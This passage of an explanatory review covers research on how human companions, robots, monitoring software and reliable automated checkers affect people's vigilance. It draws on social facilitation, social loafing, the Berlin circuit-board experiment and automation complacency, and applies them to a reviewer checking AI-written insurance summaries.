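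The other person's skill can also affect performance. Across three studies in *Psyched Up or Psyched Out?*, which used anagrams, video games and results from the Masters golf tournament, people did better alongside a strong performer than a weak one when each worked independently. When they had to compete directly with a strong performer, they did worse. None of these tasks tested vigilance, but the distinction is relevant to any office that displays a reviewer's speed next to a much faster colleague's.

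Most of the companions in these experiments were silent, but a 2024 dissertation at the University of Central Florida included companions who spoke. Its 236 participants were assigned to eight conditions: working alone, or with a bystander, an evaluator, a silent coactor, or an observer or coactor who made either supportive or unsupportive remarks. People responded more slowly when a coactor made remarks of either kind. Supportive remarks made people feel they had put in more effort. Unsupportive remarks made people more reluctant to report a target than supportive remarks did. Yet people with an unsupportive observer performed better than those with a silent coactor or a bystander.

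With about 30 people in each condition, the individual comparisons are uncertain. Baron's theory would predict the slower responses, since a coactor who talks competes with the task for attention. The change in criterion is a more specific warning for designers of talkative assistants. If criticism makes reviewers reluctant to report errors, an assistant that questions their decisions could lead them to let more errors through, even if they are paying close attention. Encouragement might have the opposite effect, but the dissertation compared critical remarks with supportive ones, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference.

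## Whether robots, virtual agents and monitoring software have the same effect

The insurance reviewer's AI colleague may have an animated face, a voice or only a text box, and it may record everything she does, but it cannot sit behind her or glance up from a book as a person could. Researchers have studied whether machines affect people's performance as human company does, but mostly with robots and animated characters, and seldom on vigilance tasks.

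### Artificial companions during a watch

Two projects at George Mason University did use vigilance tasks. In 2015, Mandell, Smith and three colleagues predicted that more human-looking companions would help more, because people would be more inclined to think of them as having minds. In their first experiment, people rated how far a human, a robot and a non-social agent had internal states such as emotions and preferences, and they gave higher ratings to agents that looked more human. In the second, people did a vigilance task with these kinds of agent, and their performance did not depend on how much of a mind they attributed to the agent.

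Smith (2016) tested five agents in *The Effect of Perceived Humanness in Non-Human Agents on Social Facilitation* and found that people did better with every agent except a blend of 70% human and 30% robot. With the blend, their performance fell significantly over the session. Smith had expected performance to rise steadily with the agents' humanness.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Neither project found that more humanlike agents help more, and the 2015 experiment could not have shown the drop because it had no agent close to the blend. The projects seem to disagree about whether artificial company helps at all, but Mandell and Smith's conclusion is about differences between agents. The comparison would have looked the same whether all three agents had helped equally or none had helped.

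It is also unclear whether the benefit Smith found was social. A later eye-tracking experiment from the same laboratory used five images, four of faces that were 0%, 30%, 70% and 100% human and one non-social control. If Smith used the same five, even the control improved performance, and people may have benefited from having something to look at.

Smith ran further experiments to explain why the blend was different. The blend might hold people's gaze, use up mental capacity as they try to decide what it is, or distract them because it is new. An eye-tracking experiment tested whether it held their gaze by measuring how quickly they could look away from a face towards something at the edge of the screen. All the images delayed them, but the blend delayed them no more than the others.

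The decline with the blend may not need a special explanation. Performance normally declines during a vigilance task, so the lack of a significant decline with the other four agents is more surprising. Even if all five agents had similar effects, one could easily show a significant decline while the others did not. This evidence is too weak to guide the choice of an assistant's face.

### Robots and virtual people on other tasks

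There are more experiments on other tasks, but their results are no more consistent. In *Social facilitation with social robots?* (2012), Riether, Hegel and colleagues gave 106 people easy and complex tasks, some mental and some physical. People worked alone or with either a person or a robot present, and both kinds of company produced the classic pattern of better performance on easy tasks and worse performance on complex ones. *Social facilitation effects of virtual humans* (2006), a Georgia Tech thesis, had found the same pattern with an animated person on a computer screen, using anagrams, mazes, arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

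Later results were weaker. Koban, Haggadone and Banks, in *The Observant Android*, found only limited benefits and harms from a social robot in the room. Another group of robotics researchers repeatedly failed to reproduce established findings on social facilitation. They concluded that their field had relied too readily on results from psychology.

People's beliefs about a robot may explain some of the variation. In one experiment, people did the Stroop task, in which they name the colour of a word's ink even when the word spells a different colour. A humanoid robot's presence helped them only if they had talked with it beforehand. But in another experiment, a short conversation with a small humanoid robot slightly harmed performance. Koelsch (2021) noted in *Impact of social presence of humanoid robots* that it remained unclear whether a robot's effect also depends on its ability to evaluate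 people. This is the most important question about an AI colleague that logs a reviewer's decisions.

A robot's behaviour matters too. Robohub, a robotics news site, describes an experiment in which people making decisions opposite a humanoid robot called iCub responded more slowly when it met their gaze than when it looked away, perhaps because ignoring its gaze took effort. In an experiment by Shiomi (2016), people put more effort into a simple, monotonous task if they touched the robot that had asked them to do it, or if it touched them. The monotony makes this task more like a vigilance task than most of the others, but Shiomi studied effort, and a reviewer can try harder without noticing more errors.

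The most realistic of these experiments involved professional firefighters in Poland. In *Moderators of Social Facilitation Effect in Virtual Reality*, Strojny, Dużmańska-Misiarczyk and colleagues (2020) analysed 44 men who wore a headset and treated the victims of a simulated road accident for five minutes. For half of them, the scene included 18 virtual bystanders, who followed them with their eyes and in some cases filmed them on phones. The firefighters with bystanders made an average of 8.3 errors and the others made 9.7, but the difference was not significant.

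Strojny and colleagues did find an effect among firefighters who felt strongly that the virtual people were there with them. Among these men, those with bystanders made about four fewer errors than those without. The result was similar for men who found the scene realistic. This suggests that an artificial audience affects people only if they experience it as an audience.

One reason to doubt this is that only 8 of the 22 men with bystanders were above the point at which their sense of company began to matter. The men rated that sense after the task, so whatever made some of them perform well may also have made the scene more convincing. Strojny and colleagues also counted errors without dividing them by the number of actions. Men with bystanders took about 21 actions on average and the others about 25, and errors made up 39% of actions in one group and 38% in the other. Across the whole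 sample, the firefighters with bystanders may have made fewer mistakes only because they did less. A document reviewer who slows down under observation could also make fewer mistakes just by reviewing less.

### Seeing a companion and being seen

A person in the room is usually both a companion and an observer. Olga Sutskova, Atsushi Senju and Tim Smith separated the effect of a visible companion from that of a hidden observer in three experiments. All three used a reasoning task in which people match shapes and patterns, with a few seconds for each answer. The task tests concentration more than vigilance, because the targets are not rare and people don't have to keep watch for long.

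Sutskova, Senju and Smith (2023), in *Cognitive Impact of Social Virtual Reality*, analysed data from 103 people who did the task in a virtual room. Each shared the room with a human-looking character, a camera on a tripod or an office fan. The researchers told half of them that a person would watch them at certain times, and the other half that an AI would. A message on the screen showed when the watching began and ended. In fact nobody was watching, and software controlled every movement in the room.

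The character made people worse at the task, no matter who they thought controlled it. On hard trials, they were right 81% of the time with the character, 91% with the camera and 88% with the fan. The character's human form seems to have distracted them, since the fan made the same movements without this effect.

The effects of being watched were smaller:

| Supposed observer | Correct, unwatched | Correct, watched | Response time, unwatched | Response time, watched |
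|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 92.5% | 91.0% | 1,819 ms | 1,873 ms |
| An AI | 89.5% | 89.2% | 1,841 ms | 1,873 ms |

An AI observer may well have a weaker effect than a human one, but the experiment by Sutskova and colleagues does not rule out an equal effect. They concluded that being monitored by a person, but not by an AI, affected performance, which is stronger than their data allow. Being watched by an AI also slowed people significantly, by about 32 milliseconds compared with 54 for a person. Accuracy fell significantly only among those who believed a person was watching, but that does not establish a difference between the two groups. The planned test of whether the type of observer changed the effect of being watched on easy and hard trials was not significant.

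These figures also leave out people who doubt that anyone is watching, though an employer can't exclude reviewers for such doubts. The researchers excluded 19 participants because they didn't believe what they had been told about the observer.

A companion had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment on video calls. Sutskova, Senju and Smith, in *Impact of Video-Mediated Online Social Presence and Observance on Cognitive Performance*, analysed 54 people who did the same kind of task at home. Their companion was a researcher on live video, a cartoon character that they knew a researcher controlled, or the same character presented as an AI. On hard trials, people were right 82% of the time with a companion on the call and 78% alone, and they answered about 95 milliseconds faster with a companion. The benefit did not differ significantly between types of companion, and whether the companion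 was watching had no systematic effect.

The group with the supposed AI performed best overall and the group with the live human performed worst, but the people assigned to the AI may already have been better at the task. Each group had only 18 people, and its average included the trials that they did alone. The difference is therefore weak evidence that people perform better with an AI present than with a human.

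Company helped on video calls but did harm in virtual reality, and Sutskova and colleagues suggest this is because people need to feel present themselves. Participants in the headset had no visible body, whereas those on a call could see that they were on camera. In *Deconstructing Mere Presence and Audience Effect During Videoconferencing*, Sutskova, Senju and Smith (2025) tested this idea by switching each part of a call on and off. People were more accurate on hard trials when the researcher could see them, and faster on easy ones when they shared their screen. Seeing the researcher's cartoon character made no significant difference.

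This is the most encouraging result for an AI without a face. If the benefit comes from being observed, the insurance reviewer's assistant does not need a face, as long as she knows it can monitor her work. But participants in this experiment knew that a human researcher was behind the character, so the results do not show that an AI observer would have the same effect.

*Social Facilitation of Creative Reflection* (Sutskova and Ford, 2026), a position paper about creative work with no new data, calls for experiments with current AI agents. Sutskova and Ford point out that people now take personal advice from language models and see them as more independent, so the models may have more social influence than the scripted characters in older experiments. They also cite the older view that artificial agents can never affect people as much as humans do because they have no real power over people's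 lives. However, an AI that reports a reviewer's mistakes to her manager does have some power over her life.

In the video-call experiment, observation had a statistically clear effect only on the speed of easy trials, and only when the observer was a cartoon character that a researcher controlled. Observation had no significant effect when the researcher appeared on live video. The experiment therefore did not show that only observation by a real human changed performance, although Sutskova and Ford describe it that way.

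### Software that records and scores work

Employers can make people feel observed more simply, by installing software that records their work. This electronic performance monitoring is an evaluative presence, in the terms used for human company, because workers know that someone could use the record to judge them, even if the software itself does not.

In 1995, Aiello and Kolb tested monitoring software in a laboratory data-entry task. Skilled people typed more entries when the software monitored them and less skilled people typed fewer, which matches the classic pattern of social facilitation. Unmonitored people were among the least stressed.

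Evidence on vigilance itself comes mainly from *Understanding Human Performance and Social Presence*, a 2018 University of Central Florida dissertation. It treated monitoring software as a form of social presence and found that the software improved performance. Claypoole and Szalma found a significant benefit from a human evaluator but not from a bystander, so the prospect of being evaluated may matter even when no evaluator is in the room.

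Research on work in general is much less favourable to monitoring. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but they did find that it increases stress. Workers had more positive attitudes when the monitoring was transparent and less invasive. An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, reported that monitoring without an explicit purpose did not improve performance. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 233 results from 70 samples and also found almost no relationship between monitoring and performance.

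These averages do not rule out a benefit for vigilance. If monitoring helps skilled workers and harms unskilled ones, as Aiello and Kolb found, the two effects could cancel out in a meta-analysis. Watching for rare events is also unusually monotonous, so people doing it may gain more from added motivation than people doing varied work. But participants in an experiment lasting less than an hour have little time to get used to being monitored, whereas an office worker may stop thinking about the software after a few weeks. Researchers would need to run a vigilance experiment over many shifts to find out whether the benefit lasts.

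The effect of monitoring software also depends on what it records. If it counts how many summaries the insurance reviewer finishes in an hour, she can improve her score by skimming. Aiello and Kolb's skilled typists produced more entries, but in a review job greater output may mean less checking. To encourage her to catch errors, the software or a manager would have to measure how many she misses, which is possible only if someone already knows where some of the errors are.

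An AI can also do the judging itself, and people may react to this differently. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments. In two of them, people generated ideas while either a human or an algorithm monitored and evaluated them. Those under the algorithm performed worse and criticised the surveillance more. In another, people who imagined working in a call centre objected less to an algorithm meant to help them develop than to one meant to evaluate them.

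In virtual reality, by contrast, the supposed AI observer seemed to affect people slightly less than the human one. The studies are hard to compare, because generating ideas depends on willingness to contribute, while the matching task depends mainly on concentration. They still suggest that a reviewer might ignore an AI evaluator because she doubts that it can judge her, or resent it and put in less effort, and neither response would make her more vigilant.

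### Conversation as a remedy for drowsiness

The best case that AI can sharpen attention comes from driving. A person supervising a partly automated car has little to do yet must be ready to take over, so the job resembles a laboratory vigilance task. A voice assistant can talk to drivers without taking their eyes off the road.

In 2018, David Large and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested whether talking with a digital assistant helps drivers stay alert. Twenty people followed another car along a quiet motorway in a driving simulator for half an hour in the afternoon, when people are often sleepy. They did this once without conversation and once with an assistant that talked to them. With the assistant, they stayed in their lane better, responded earlier to a potential hazard, looked around the scene more and felt less sleepy. However, they were steering the car themselves,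 and an experimenter secretly operated the assistant.

Mahajan, Large and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the effectiveness of a digital voice assistant to maintain driver alertness in partially automated vehicles*, tested 24 people in a simulated car that did most of the driving. A voice assistant talked about the road and traffic. During the drive with the assistant, people felt less sleepy, had wider pupils, and looked more often at their mirrors and at surrounding vehicles. Those who talked to it more were also quicker to take back the steering when the car prompted them.

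These experiments fit the old finding that a telephone call in the middle of Mackworth's clock test restored performance, and the view that attention suffers when arousal is too low. But neither compared the assistant with a passenger, a radio programme or a short break, so the benefit may have come from stimulation of any kind rather than from artificial company. Responding faster to a loud, unmistakable request to take over also does not show that a driver would notice a problem the car has missed, which is the harder part of supervising it.

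The benefit may not carry over to reading. A driver listens to the assistant while looking at the road, but the insurance reviewer needs language for both the conversation and the summaries. If the assistant talks while she is comparing a summary with a claim file, the conversation competes with her reading and may slow her down, as the talking coactors did in the 2024 Florida dissertation. Conversation between batches of summaries seems safer, and it would also give her a break.

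What the assistant talks about probably matters as well. Mahajan and colleagues' assistant talked about the road, so people had to look at what they were supposed to be monitoring to answer it. An assistant that asked the reviewer about the last claim she had read might have a similar effect, while one that chatted about her weekend would be closer to the optional video in Drody and colleagues' experiment.

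### An assistant made of text

Many of the AI systems whose work people now check communicate through a chat window, a comment in a document or a request for approval. They have no face or voice. Unlike a robot, they also have no gaze, no physical presence in the room and no movement to attract attention.

Research on other artificial companions suggests that a face, a voice and physical presence matter. Social facilitation seemed strongest when virtual humans had both a face and a voice, rather than only one of them. People also judged robots to be more persuasive and less distracting when the robots were physically present than when they appeared on a screen. A text assistant has even fewer of these features than a robot on a screen, so if its effect depends on the sense of sharing a space with someone, that effect should be very weak.

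A text box may have an advantage over a human-looking character, because it is unlikely to distract a reviewer as much if it stays still while she reads. In Sutskova and colleagues' virtual room, people were about six percentage points less accurate on hard trials with a human-looking character present than with an office fan. Frequent messages could still interrupt the reviewer, and she may find it hard to ignore a request for an answer.

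Unlike most of the robots, a text assistant can also read every summary she passes, remember her decisions and comment on them in detail. If people respond mainly to their work being visible, as the 2025 video-call experiment suggests, these abilities could make it an effective observer even without a body. But she would have to believe that it understands the work well enough to judge it and that its judgement has consequences. The robots and cartoon characters in most of these experiments gave people little reason to believe either.

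No published experiment seems to have tested a text-only AI as a companion or observer on a vigilance task. A simple test would have one group check documents alone, another beside an assistant that neither helped nor recorded anything, and a third beside an assistant that recorded their decisions for a supervisor. The researchers would need to plant enough known errors in the documents to measure hits and false alarms separately, and run sessions long enough to show whether the assistant slowed the vigilance decrement or only raised performance from the start. They would also have to stop the assistant from flagging errors, because people who expect it to find them have a reason to look less carefully.

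## What happens when a person and a machine check the same work

Suppose the insurance company adds a second AI that compares each summary with the claim file before the reviewer reads it. If she leaves some of the checking to this AI, the errors it misses are more likely to go out uncorrected.

Psychologists studied this problem in groups of people long before anyone shared a checking task with a machine. They found that people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone. Some of the loss in rope pulling comes from poor coordination, but people also put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing.

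### When people loaf

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarizes the conditions that encourage loafing, drawing mainly on a 1993 meta-analysis by Karau and Williams. People loaf more when nobody can identify or evaluate their individual contributions, when they place little value on the task, when their partner performs well, or when their work merely duplicates their partner's. They loaf less on difficult tasks, probably because they feel the group needs them.

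Most of these conditions could apply in the insurance office. The second AI reads every summary the reviewer reads, and it is usually right. If her manager learns only how many errors they both missed, he can't tell how carefully she worked. He could find out by recording which errors she caught herself.

This helps to explain why the presence of others can improve performance in some experiments and reduce it in others. Anyone can compare two people's results when they work side by side on separate tasks, but not see what each of them contributed to a shared result. People can also do the opposite of loafing and work harder to make up for a partner who is performing badly, which is called social compensation.

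### Double checks by two people

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek tested whether two people monitor an automated system better than one. Participants did several tasks at once, including checking the system's decisions. Some checked alone and others with a partner who checked at the same time. Team members who expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' findings combined, the teams did no better than a single person.

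A 25% loss would not normally cancel the whole benefit of a second checker. If a lone participant found 70% of the failures, two partners who each found a quarter fewer would still find 77% between them, if they missed failures independently. So the partners may have tended to miss the same failures, or lone participants may have found nearly all of them. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest advantage.

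The loss disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance. These participants found about as many failures as people working alone, and the teams did better than individuals. This is good evidence that the original loss came at least partly from reduced motivation, since the partner and the task had not changed.

In 2022, Cymek and Manzey studied checks done one after the other. Participants checked the quality of chemical products while also doing two other tasks. When the second checker could see the ratings of a first checker who was nearly always right, the second checked less and missed more defects than people working alone. Second checkers did not put the effort they saved into their other tasks. When the first checker's ratings were hidden, neither partner reduced their effort. Teams still found more defects than individuals did, whether the ratings were visible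 or hidden.

An older experiment by Conte and Jacobs is closer to the insurance reviewer's job, because people checked a document for errors. When a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, the second reviewer spent less time and missed more errors. This did not happen when the first reviewer was less reliable.

People seem to respond more to what they see of a partner's work than to what they are told about the partner. Bertović told some participants that a highly experienced colleague had already inspected images of a copper part for flaws, and told others only that another person had. The first inspector had found just 66% of the flaws. The two groups performed equally well, which suggests that seeing the colleague's mistakes outweighed the description. If the same is true of AI, a vendor's claims about accuracy may affect a reviewer less than several weeks of finding nothing to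 correct.

Checking together can also be worse than checking separately. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who collaborated. This fits Cymek and Manzey's finding that people loafed only when they could see their partner's answers. But collaboration can reduce accuracy in other ways, such as when one person defers to the other.

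### The circuit-board experiment

The best-known test with a machine partner is *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), by Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch at the Technical University of Berlin. They analysed data from 42 students who spent about 90 minutes inspecting 320 images of circuit boards for cracked components, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurry except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each board people examined and how long they took.

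Twenty of the students worked in a team with an industrial robot arm called Panda. They watched it move a webcam over a tray of boards and pause above each one. The researchers told them that the robot would inspect every board first and mark the defects in red, and that they should find any defects it had missed and remove any wrong marks. The robot did not inspect anything, and the researchers had chosen the marks in advance. The other 22 students searched the same images without marks and believed that the robot was inspecting a different set.

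The images came in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. The robot appeared to have found every defect in the first three blocks but missed five in the last. Students teamed with the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five, while students working alone found 4.23.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how much of each board they searched or how fast, although the researchers had expected the robot's teammates to search less or search faster. On average, both groups uncovered between 87.5% and 92% of each image. Both sped up with practice, from about 19 seconds per image in the first block to 11 seconds by the end. Afterwards, both said they had tried hard, performed well and felt responsible for the task. The formal comparisons of area and time left out the last block, so they do not directly show how the groups searched when the robot was missing defects.

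Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suggest that people working with the robot kept moving the window over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. Studies of older automation have similarly found people looking at the relevant information without taking it in. If this explanation is right, an employer who tracks how long a reviewer spends on each document, or how far she scrolls, could easily miss the problem.

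### How far the result can be trusted

The main result depends on very few events. The averages imply that students working alone missed 17 of 110 chances to find an unmarked defect, while those teamed with the robot missed 34 of 100. The difference was significant in a one-sided test (Z = −1.83, p = 0.029), which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers predicted worse detection in advance. However, they expected reduced effort to cause it, and their measures of effort showed no reduction.

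Scores also varied much more among people who worked with the robot, with a standard deviation of 1.59 defects, against 0.92 for those who worked alone. A few people who missed most of the five defects could therefore account for much of the difference between the groups, even if the rest searched as well as those who worked alone.

The two groups may have differed before the experiment began. The researchers advertised the team condition as a study of human–robot collaboration and the solo condition as a study of visual inspection, so that people would know beforehand whether they would work with a robot. Students who choose a robot study may be more interested in robots, or more inclined to trust them. All the participants had a background in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, so they may have known more than most about the risks of relying on automation.

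The robot's marks also changed the search itself, which is a more basic difficulty. Someone working alone found a defect in about one in four images. The robot's teammates spent about an hour going through 240 images without seeing an unmarked defect. Because of the prevalence effect, they might have missed more even if they had felt solely responsible. The marks may also have drawn their attention away from the rest of the board.

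The paper does not analyse false alarms either, so it cannot show whether the teammates became less able to recognise defects or only more reluctant to report them. A student who saw a faint scratch that the robot had not marked might reasonably have concluded that the robot had examined it and found it harmless. The student would then have been applying a stricter response criterion (c), and could still have been paying close attention.

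Students in the solo group also saw the robot demonstrated and heard it working behind a partition, so the robot's presence alone cannot explain the difference between the groups. The researchers also switched it off after about 30 minutes, long before the first unmarked defect appeared. The experiment compares sharing a check with doing it alone, and doesn't show whether a robot's presence makes people more or less vigilant.

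To separate loafing from the effects of the marks, researchers could give a third group the same marks but describe them as part of the image software, with each student solely responsible for the result. If that group missed as many defects as the robot's teammates, teamwork would explain few of the misses. The distinction matters because feedback on individual performance might improve motivation but may not help someone who has learned that the marks leave no defects to find.

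### The arithmetic of a second check

An error gets through a double check only if both checkers miss it:

share missed by both = share missed by the first checker × share of those errors that the second checker also misses

The robot missed 5 of 96 defects, or 5.2%. Students working alone missed 15.4% of the five critical defects, and the robot's teammates missed 34%. For every 1,000 defects, these rates give:

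| Who checks | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| A person alone | 154 |
| The robot alone | 52 |
| The robot, then a person as careful as one working alone | 8 |
| The robot, then a person as careful as its teammates | 18 |

The teammates' lower performance more than doubles the number of missed defects, from 8 to 18, but the team still misses far fewer than either the person or the robot alone. A fully independent checker would prevent 44 of the robot's 52 misses. The person working in the team prevents 34, which is 78% of that benefit. An employer can use the fall from 52 misses to 18 to decide whether to have a second checker, and the gap between 18 and 8 to decide how to organise the check.

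With these rates, the robot would have to miss more than 45% of defects before the team did worse than a person working alone. People would probably stop relying on a partner long before it got that bad, as they did in Conte and Jacobs's experiment. The calculation assumes that the person never removes a correct mark, and it leaves out the cost of false alarms.

It also assumes that the robot's misses are no harder for people to find than other defects. This was true in Berlin because the researchers chose which defects the robot would miss. Students working alone found about 80% of all defects and 85% of the five the robot missed, so those five may have been slightly easier than average.

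An AI that checks insurance summaries might miss the same errors as a person would. For example, both might overlook a wrong accident date if the sentence containing it fits everything else in the claim. Suppose the AI misses 52 of every 1,000 errors and an attentive reviewer could find only half of those. Together they would miss 26, even with no loafing. If she could find none of them, her check would add nothing, however hard she worked. The benefit of a second checker therefore depends on how much the two checkers' mistakes differ, as well as on their effort.

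### Attempts to find the effect again

An earlier Berlin experiment with a robot found little sign of loafing. Onnasch and Panayotidis had people fill gift bags with cotton balls alone, with another person, or with a robot. People filled as many bags and made as few mistakes with a partner as they did alone. Those working with the robot reported the least effort, but the difference was not statistically significant. Effort is also easier to see in bag filling than in error checking, because the filled bags can be counted.

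Cymek's 2024 study is the closest to a repeat of the circuit-board experiment, though the supposed partner was a person. Participants searched 320 simulated breast X-rays for the letter E while ignoring the similar letter F. Only one image in ten contained an E, and coloured frames warned people who were taking too long.

In the first experiment, partners could not see each other's marks, and neither the first nor the second inspector loafed. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Two people who each found 40% independently would be expected to find about 65% between them, so these pairs lost nothing by sharing the task.

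In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner. For three blocks, the marks covered every target. In the last block there were no marks, and second inspectors found an average of 3.05 of the nine targets. People working alone found 3.21, and the difference was not significant. Second inspectors raised fewer false alarms over the whole experiment, averaging 0.42 against 1.58 for people working alone. Cymek suggests that they had adopted a stricter criterion.

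First inspectors, who knew that someone would see their marks, spent 8.9 seconds on each image, significantly longer than the 7.0 seconds that second inspectors spent. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which did not differ significantly from either. This suggests that the order of a shared check affects how people approach it, but it is not clear evidence that second inspectors did less than they would have alone.

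These results weaken the case for a general loafing effect but do not directly contradict the circuit-board result. The letter search was much harder, and people loaf less when a task is difficult. The supposed partner also failed more obviously. When all the marks vanished, second inspectors had reason to suspect a problem, and they searched slightly more of each image in the last block. The robot still marked 19 of 24 defects, so its teammates had little warning. If this explains the difference, an AI checker that misses an occasional error may be harder to guard against than one that stops working altogether. However, each group had only about 20 people, so the two studies could also differ by chance.

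Cymek and Manzey found the larger losses when people were doing three tasks at once, so Cymek suspects that a heavy workload encourages people to rely on their partner. Checking summaries while answering messages in an office may be more like that situation than like a quiet search for letters, but no experiment has yet compared the same shared check with and without other tasks.

### Partners that exist only as software

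Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch chose a robot because they thought people would be more likely to treat something with a body as a teammate. They therefore expected loafing to be most likely with robots and called for tests with AI that has no body.

There are reasons to expect more loafing with such an AI as well as less. People may worry less about disappointing a machine than a colleague. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), which reports field experiments on teamwork, argues that people risk less socially when they hand work to an AI because there is no relationship to protect. It also cites studies in which people put in less effort when an AI's predictions were confident. An AI that writes "no problems found" beside a summary might reduce effort more than a robot that leaves a board unmarked.

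Direct evidence on loafing with AI is mixed and mostly comes from other kinds of work. In experiments on human–AI teams, *Idle Minds* (2025) found that the effect on loafing depended on how present the AI seemed and how confident people were in their own knowledge. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held discussions with a generative AI agent. The member of each pair with stronger preferences reported less loafing when the agent took part in the main conversation than when it was on the periphery or in a separate conversation. The other member reported no difference. These were self-reports of effort, and the circuit-board experiment shows that such reports can miss a difference in detection.

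Working with an AI might even make people feel more responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), 302 people were asked to imagine that they processed bank loans with either an AI or a human teammate, and that the team had discriminated against applicants. The story didn't indicate who was at fault. People rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one. Three further studies found differences of 9 to 14 points, including when people judged someone else's responsibility. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, which seemed to explain why they held the human more responsible.

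This counts against the idea that people simply pass responsibility to the machine. But the participants were assigning responsibility for an error that had already happened, and none had to find one. In the circuit-board experiment, the people who worked with the robot also said they felt responsible, but they still found fewer defects than the students who worked alone.

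## Why a reliable AI makes its errors harder to catch

In the circuit-board experiment, the robot's long run of correct marks could have made its teammates search less carefully even if they never thought of it as a partner. The AI that writes the insurance reviewer's summaries could affect her in the same way, although it does none of her checking.

After a long run of correct AI summaries, a reviewer may open fewer claim files, or open them all but take in less of what they contain. Even when she pays full attention, she may let more errors through, because an odd sentence is weaker evidence of a mistake when almost everything the AI writes is right.

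### How success reduces checking

Researchers use the term automation complacency when people do too little to check an automated system that has usually been right. The idea comes from aviation. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, cites Wiener's 1981 warning that over-reliance on automated systems could make pilots complacent.

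*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes how complacency could build up. Each time the system is right, the person trusts it a little more and checks it a little less carefully. Because the system is usually right, the weaker checks have no visible consequences, which encourages the person to check even less. When the system does fail, the person is no longer looking at the evidence that would reveal the failure. Noticing a failure reduces the person's trust and leads them to check again, but a very reliable system rarely fails, and a person who has stopped checking will miss some of the failures that do occur.

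Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In two experiments, 40 people worked on a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice any the routine missed. The routine detected a constant percentage of malfunctions, either low or high, for some people and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the switching one.

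The study compared systems of constant and changing reliability, and some of the constant ones performed poorly. Complacency may therefore depend more on whether a system behaves predictably than on how good it is. People whose system kept changing in reliability had a regular reason to check it again.

When people had nothing to do except monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) likewise found across the research they reviewed that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A reviewer who only checks summaries may therefore be at less risk of complacency than a claims handler who checks them between telephone calls. However, a malfunction on a gauge is easy to recognise once someone looks at it, while many errors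 in a document are not.

Parasuraman and Manzey distinguish complacency from automation bias, in which people rely on a system's advice, or its lack of warning, instead of looking for evidence themselves. Automation bias can lead someone to follow wrong advice (a commission error) or fail to act because the system gave no warning (an omission error). The reviewer is complacent if she stops opening claim files because the summaries are always right. She shows automation bias if she reads the file, sees that a date looks wrong and still passes the summary because the AI rated it "high confidence". Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap because both depend largely on where people direct their attention.

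### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues examined what people do just before they follow wrong advice. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When an alarm sounded, they had to work out which of nine possible faults had occurred and order the right repair. They had already trained for a full session and passed a test on the faults.

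A control group of 14 students diagnosed every fault themselves. The other 42 had an automated aid that displayed a diagnosis with each alarm. Some versions of the aid also recommended actions or carried them out. The researchers told these students that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis. To check, they had to click on particular gauges, which then stayed visible for ten seconds. The computer could therefore record what each student had looked at and for how long.

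The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed one. Of the 42 students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. In the control group, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard to identify.

Of those 18 students, 11 had opened every gauge they needed, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. Complacency, in the sense of not checking, therefore doesn't explain why these 11 missed the mistake. Students who caught it spent longer than usual on each gauge, which suggests that they noticed something odd and stopped to think about it. Those who missed it moved on at their normal speed. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something directly in front of them.

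Reaction times alone could not show what the students had taken in, so a second experiment added questions. In it, 88 students used the most highly automated version of the aid. The simulation stopped as soon as they accepted or rejected the aid's final, wrong diagnosis, and they then answered questions about what they had just checked and what the gauges had shown.

Of the eleven students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, although the gauge they had opened showed a much lower flow. Only one student knew about all the contradictory readings and followed the aid anyway. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four could not recall all the readings.

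Five people are too few to show how common this is, but the finding supports the suggestion that the robot's teammates in the circuit-board experiment looked at defects without taking them in. If a summary gave the accident date as 12 March, the insurance reviewer might look at "21 March" in the claim file and remember confirming the 12th.

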